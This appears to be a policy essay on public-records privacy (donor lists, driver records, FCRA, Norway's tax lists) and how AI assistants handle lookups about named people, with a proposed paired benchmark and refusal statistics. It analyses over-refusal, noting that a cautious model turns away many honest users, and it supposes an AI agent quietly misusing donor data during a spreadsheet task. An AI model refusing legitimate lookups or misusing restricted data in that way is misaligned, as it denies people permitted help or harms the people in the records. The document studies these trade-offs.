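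The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 sets a similar list for driver records, with 14 permitted kinds of use. Insurers may use the records to investigate claims, and litigants may use them to find people they need to serve with papers. Researchers may use them if they do not publish the personal information or use it to contact anyone. Most recipients who pass the data on must record who received it and for what purpose, and keep that record for five years. Lying to obtain the data is unlawful. If a request fits none of the permitted uses, a state may send the driver a copy of the request and release the information only if the driver agrees.

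Anyone may read the records of campaign donors, but there are limits on how they may use them. Political committees must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year. Under guidance from the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2009), nobody may use these details to ask for donations or for commercial purposes, although newspapers and academics may use them in their work. Committees may plant up to ten invented donors in each report. If a sales letter arrives for one of them, the committee knows somebody has misused the list.

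The ban even covers a use that reveals no donor's name. A company may not use the reports to remove people from its own marketing list, because that makes the list more valuable. An AI agent could easily do this as one step in cleaning a spreadsheet, and the finished spreadsheet would show no sign of it.

Two cases show how much an added detail can matter. Political Contributions Data sold lists of donors, including executives at the 700 largest American corporations. In 1991 a federal appeals court found the sales lawful, largely because the lists had no postal addresses or telephone numbers, according to the FEC. Legi-Tech copied donors' details into a database, added their telephone numbers and collected $273,869 from at least 42 customers. It knew that some customers were asking the donors for money. In 1997 a court fined Legi-Tech $20,000 and compared the company to a list broker, the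 FEC reports.

The telephone numbers explain only part of the difference between the two rulings. The 1997 court also deferred to the FEC's reading of the law, which the 1991 court had rejected as unreasonable. But contact details let people use a list to reach donors, not just study them. The FEC accepted this distinction in its advisory opinion *AO 2021-02* (2021), confirming that combined totals, and data without contact details, do not raise the privacy concern behind the ban.

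Legislators can sometimes make a record public and still forbid particular uses of it. American courts generally protect people who repeat what a public record contains, but a federal appeals court upheld the donor rule in 1992, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to the FEC.

### A chatbot's report on a job applicant

Suppose an employer gives a chatbot an applicant's name and asks it to list any lawsuits, convictions and past employers. Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies depends on what the answer contains, what the employer will do with it and who supplied it.

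The content easily fits the definition of a consumer report, which covers "any written, oral, or other communication of any information" bearing on someone's character or general reputation, among other things. *Appendix A* (2012), from the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce the act, reproduces this definition. The employer's purpose fits it too. Information from open sources isn't exempt, since the act lists public record information among the things that nationwide agencies compile.

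It is unclear whether the supplier is a consumer reporting agency, which the U.S. Code (2011) defines as someone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for a fee or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". A paid subscription might count as a fee, but a free account probably would not. The developer of a general assistant can also argue that it built the product to answer all kinds of questions, not to produce hiring reports. A firm selling a recruitment tool built on the same model could hardly argue that.

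Spokeo, a people-search company, agreed in 2012 to pay $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without the act's protections. The commission described the case as its first about selling internet and social media data for employment screening. Spokeo insisted that it had never intended to act as a consumer reporting agency. *Spokeo to pay $800,000 in FTC settlement*, a commentary by the consumer group PIRG, quotes the complaint on a change Spokeo made to its terms of service in 2010. The FTC brought charges despite Spokeo's stated intention and new terms, but because the case settled, no court ruled on whether either put the company outside the act.

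In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which uses AI to rank candidates for large employers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they claim that the company scrapes online sources, including social media, and gives applicants no chance to correct errors. They want the court to treat the resulting "Match Score" as a consumer report, which ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) calls more direct than earlier challenges to hiring software. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case had moved to federal court by late April and that the software gives people labels such as "team player" or "introvert".

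The act as written probably covers a product marketed for screening applicants, but not a general chatbot that answers one employer's question. The applicant could lose the job either way. If the assistant sends the employer to a regulated background check, the applicant gets a consent form and a copy of the report, which a chat wouldn't provide.

### Norway's tax lists

Norway publishes what its residents earn, own and pay in tax. It has done so since at least 1863, according to a Norwegian government consultation paper. For most of that time, people read the tax lists in municipal offices. From 2001 they could easily search them online, and newspapers linked to the lists to attract readers.

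In 2014 Norway began telling people who had looked up their tax records. The lists stayed public, and anyone willing to be identified could still search them. NewsInEnglish.no's *Tax lists released, snooping reduced* reports that searches fell from 17 million in 2013 to just over 2 million in 2014. About 502,000 people made those 2014 searches, roughly four each.

There was no comparison group, but a fall that large in the year of the change is hard to explain any other way. The figures don't show which searches stopped. A tax official attributed the fall to people no longer searching out of pure curiosity. But tips from the public had also exposed many tax cheats, and someone who suspects a neighbour may hesitate to search if the neighbour will see their name.

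Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that easy access had also widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. A wider gap alone does not show whether poorer people felt worse, richer people felt better, or both. The surveys ended before searches became visible, so they cannot show whether the gaps have narrowed since. Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that transparency is not "a policy lever that is either on or off", and gave visible searches as an example of a setting in between.

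The current rules combine several such settings. According to *Search the tax lists*, a page by the Norwegian tax authority, Skatteetaten, users must be at least 16 and log in, and may view up to 500 people a month. Anyone they look up can see the user's name, birth year and postal area. The lists leave out people with a secret address, and journalists can get the lists under a separate agreement. The monthly limit and the viewing history address different kinds of profiling. The limit makes it slow to screen a whole town, and letting people see who looked them up discourages prying into one person's affairs.

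### Logging when an agent does the searching

Norway's log works because the person who wants the information does the searching. If a user asked an AI agent for a colleague's income and the agent searched through the user's own login, the colleague would see the user's name. If the agent had its own account, the colleague would learn only which company runs the agent. Norwegian firms already sold this kind of anonymity in 2015, searching on customers' behalf for 100 to 200 kroner (then about $12 to $24), according to NewsInEnglish.no. An AI assistant that offered the same service free to everyone would largely undo the 2014 change.

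American credit law has a rule for intermediaries that would fit. Under the U.S. Code (2023), anyone who obtains a consumer report to resell it must tell the original supplier who the end user is and what the purpose is, and must make reasonable efforts to verify both. A register could likewise require an agent to pass on the verified identity of the person it is working for.

Agents would also create misleading entries. On the Norwegian site, a search for the landlord who shares a name with 49 other people brings up a list of matches, and only a click on one counts as a view. A careless agent might open all 50. That would use up a tenth of the month's allowance, and 49 strangers would learn that the user had been looking at their finances. An agent should first narrow the list by age and area.

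Showing the log to the subject can be dangerous. A woman who checks a violent former husband's record may not want him to know she is thinking about him. The EU's ownership registers deal with a similar risk by telling owners only the occupation of a journalist who looks them up. A register's operator could instead keep the log private and check it for suspicious patterns, but people will change their behaviour only if they believe somebody reads it. No log records the answers a model gives from its training data or an old copy of the register.

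### A test built from pairs

Existing benchmarks rarely test whether a model can separate a proper question about an open record from an improper one. A paired test would do this by changing one feature of a prompt at a time. In one pair, a user might first ask when the next hearing is in a named landlord's deposit case, then ask for an alert whenever that landlord appears in any court. In another, the user might ask which companies the landlord directs in one prompt and where the landlord lives in the other. Since the other wording stays the same, any difference in the model's answers must come from the changed feature or from chance, and repeated runs can measure how much the answers vary by chance.

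People from press organisations and privacy groups could label the prompts separately, and the developer could keep the pairs they agree on. Some pairs should vary a feature that ought to make no difference, such as the party of a candidate with a fraud conviction. If a model answers about one party's candidate but refuses for the other's, it has a fault that its overall refusal rate would not show.

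A model's balanced accuracy on the test is the average of the share of profiling requests it refuses and the share of lookups it answers.

| | Model A | Model B | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling requests refused | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Lookups refused | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Pairs with both answers right | 35–40% | 75–85% | 0% |

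B has much higher balanced accuracy than A, although A looks safer on the first row alone. The last row is stricter because a model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both prompts correctly. The values in that row are ranges because the refusal rates do not show how often a model makes both kinds of error on the same pair.

Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, but many people would not. In 100 pairs, A wrongly answers 10 fewer profiling requests than B and wrongly refuses 50 more lookups. A is the better model if answering one profiling request does more than five times the harm of refusing one lookup. That is easy to believe for requests about home addresses, but much less plausible for a list of someone's past directorships.

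### When abuse is rare

The test contains as many profiling requests as lookups, but real traffic does not. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests about a named person is abusive, and that each model refuses at the same rates as in the test. Out of a million requests, model B would refuse 850 of the 1,000 abusive ones and 99,900, or 10 per cent, of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Only 850 of its 100,750 refusals, or 0.8 per cent, would stop abuse. For model A, the figure would be under 0.2 per cent.

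B's refusals still stop 85 per cent of the abuse. A now stops 100 more abusive requests than B but turns away about 500,000 more honest users, so it is better only if one abusive answer does more than about 5,000 times the harm of one wrongful refusal. Someone might accept that trade-off to keep addresses from stalkers, but hardly anyone would accept it for old directorships. This supports the earlier case for a firm rule on addresses and more room for judgment elsewhere.

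The abuse rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate surely differs between kinds of request. The 10 per cent refusal rate for honest requests is probably too high for everyday use, because the lookups in a paired test are written to resemble profiling requests and most real ones are not. If B refused only 1 per cent of honest requests, about 8 per cent of its refusals would stop abuse. Most people it refused would still have done nothing wrong, so it matters what a refusal offers them.

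### Dossiers built over several turns

A single prompt cannot test whether a model detects a user building a profile one question at a time. A stalker who learns a woman's workplace, car and running club can work out where to wait for her, even if no answer contains an address. OpenAI's test of its own specification uses short conversations, and Guo and Wolfe list longer ones among the planned additions.

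Checking each question separately does little good. Suppose a safeguard has a 5 per cent chance of stopping any one harmless-looking question, independently of the others. A user building a profile with six such questions would get through all of them 74 per cent of the time (0.95^6). The safeguard would interrupt a tenant asking six questions about a lawsuit exactly as often, because the difference between the two users appears only when their questions are considered together.

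A multi-turn test has to grade everything the user has learned by the end. It also needs honest conversations of the same length, or a model could pass by refusing to answer anything after the fourth question. In one of these, a tenant might ask whether anyone has sued the landlord, how the case ended, which company owns the building, who directs that company and where to send legal papers, all for a single dispute. Some scripts should end with a request to put everything on one page, because a model that treats its earlier answers as harmless text may then write the profile itself.

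No such test can catch a profile built over separate conversations, so a developer still needs to monitor use.

### Between answering and refusing

Besides answering a request for public records in full or refusing it, a model can usefully give a narrower answer, ask about the user's purpose, or point to the official register. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and for some categories of request it provides for "refusal or safe completion". Safe completion roughly means helping with the safe part of the request.

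A narrower answer suits users who accidentally ask for more than they need. A tenant may well type "tell me everything about my landlord" and care only about deposits and repairs. The assistant can report the housing cases and the company that owns the building, and leave out the divorce and the home address. This gives the tenant what they need, while a former partner who types the same words gets some court results but no profile. If the assistant misjudges what the user wants, the user can say so in the next message.

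The assistant should ask why a user wants information about someone only when the reply would change which facts it gives, because constant questions would annoy the honest majority. For example, someone who asks for a man's address might want to sue him, return his lost wallet or send flowers to his mother's funeral. The assistant can refer them to a process server, the police lost-property office or the funeral home without disclosing where he lives. Someone who lies about finding a wallet would then learn only where to hand it in.

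Pointing users to the register keeps its own protections in place, such as the warnings on offender registries and, in Norway, the notice that the person they search for will know who searched. This works poorly when the user would have to visit a distant courthouse or might pick the wrong person from 50 matches. In the second case, the assistant can at least explain which details to compare.

A grader that recognises only answers and refusals might mark the narrower answer to the former partner as a failure, even though it left out everything that made the request a profile. Graders should list in advance the facts needed for the lookup and those that only the profile adds, then count how many of each the model gave.

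### Faked purposes and paid databases

Purpose limits are weak because people can lie or stretch the truth about their purpose. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), lawyers in South Carolina asked the state for car buyers' names and addresses "in anticipation of litigation", a use the driver records law permits, and the state granted every request. The lawyers really were suing car dealers, but they used the records to send advertisements for their services to more than 34,000 people.

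The Court ruled that looking for clients is not a litigation use. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds That Solicitation Of Clients Is Not A Permitted Use* explains that when a lawyer has mixed motives, the test is the predominant purpose. The opinion also cites a defence lawyer who got a prosecutor's home address from driver records, sent her a harassing letter, and then argued that this was connected with the criminal case. A court rejected the argument.

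Both cases suggest that asking people to state a purpose rarely stops them from getting a record, but it gives a court something to compare with what they did later. That is adequate for unwanted advertising, where a penalty can make up for the harm, but not for a home address. An assistant has even less to rely on than a state office, because a user who lies to it often breaks no law and may not have given a real name.

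The other objection is that limits favour people with money. Licensed investigators may use driver records for any permitted purpose, but some tenants cannot afford to hire one. Legi-Tech's customers could pay for a donor database, and Norwegians with 200 kroner could search without being seen. If assistants refuse to provide what brokers sell, a large property company will keep screening its tenants while the tenants learn nothing about the company.

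This is a strong argument against refusing lookups, because refusals most hurt people who have no other way to find the answer. It is a weaker defence of profiling. Free profiles would help some tenants, but they would also help every former partner whom the price has so far put off, and the landlord's company would have them too. A developer can do more for the tenant by making the assistant good at lookups, for example by having it explain how to search the local court's index and what a judgment means.
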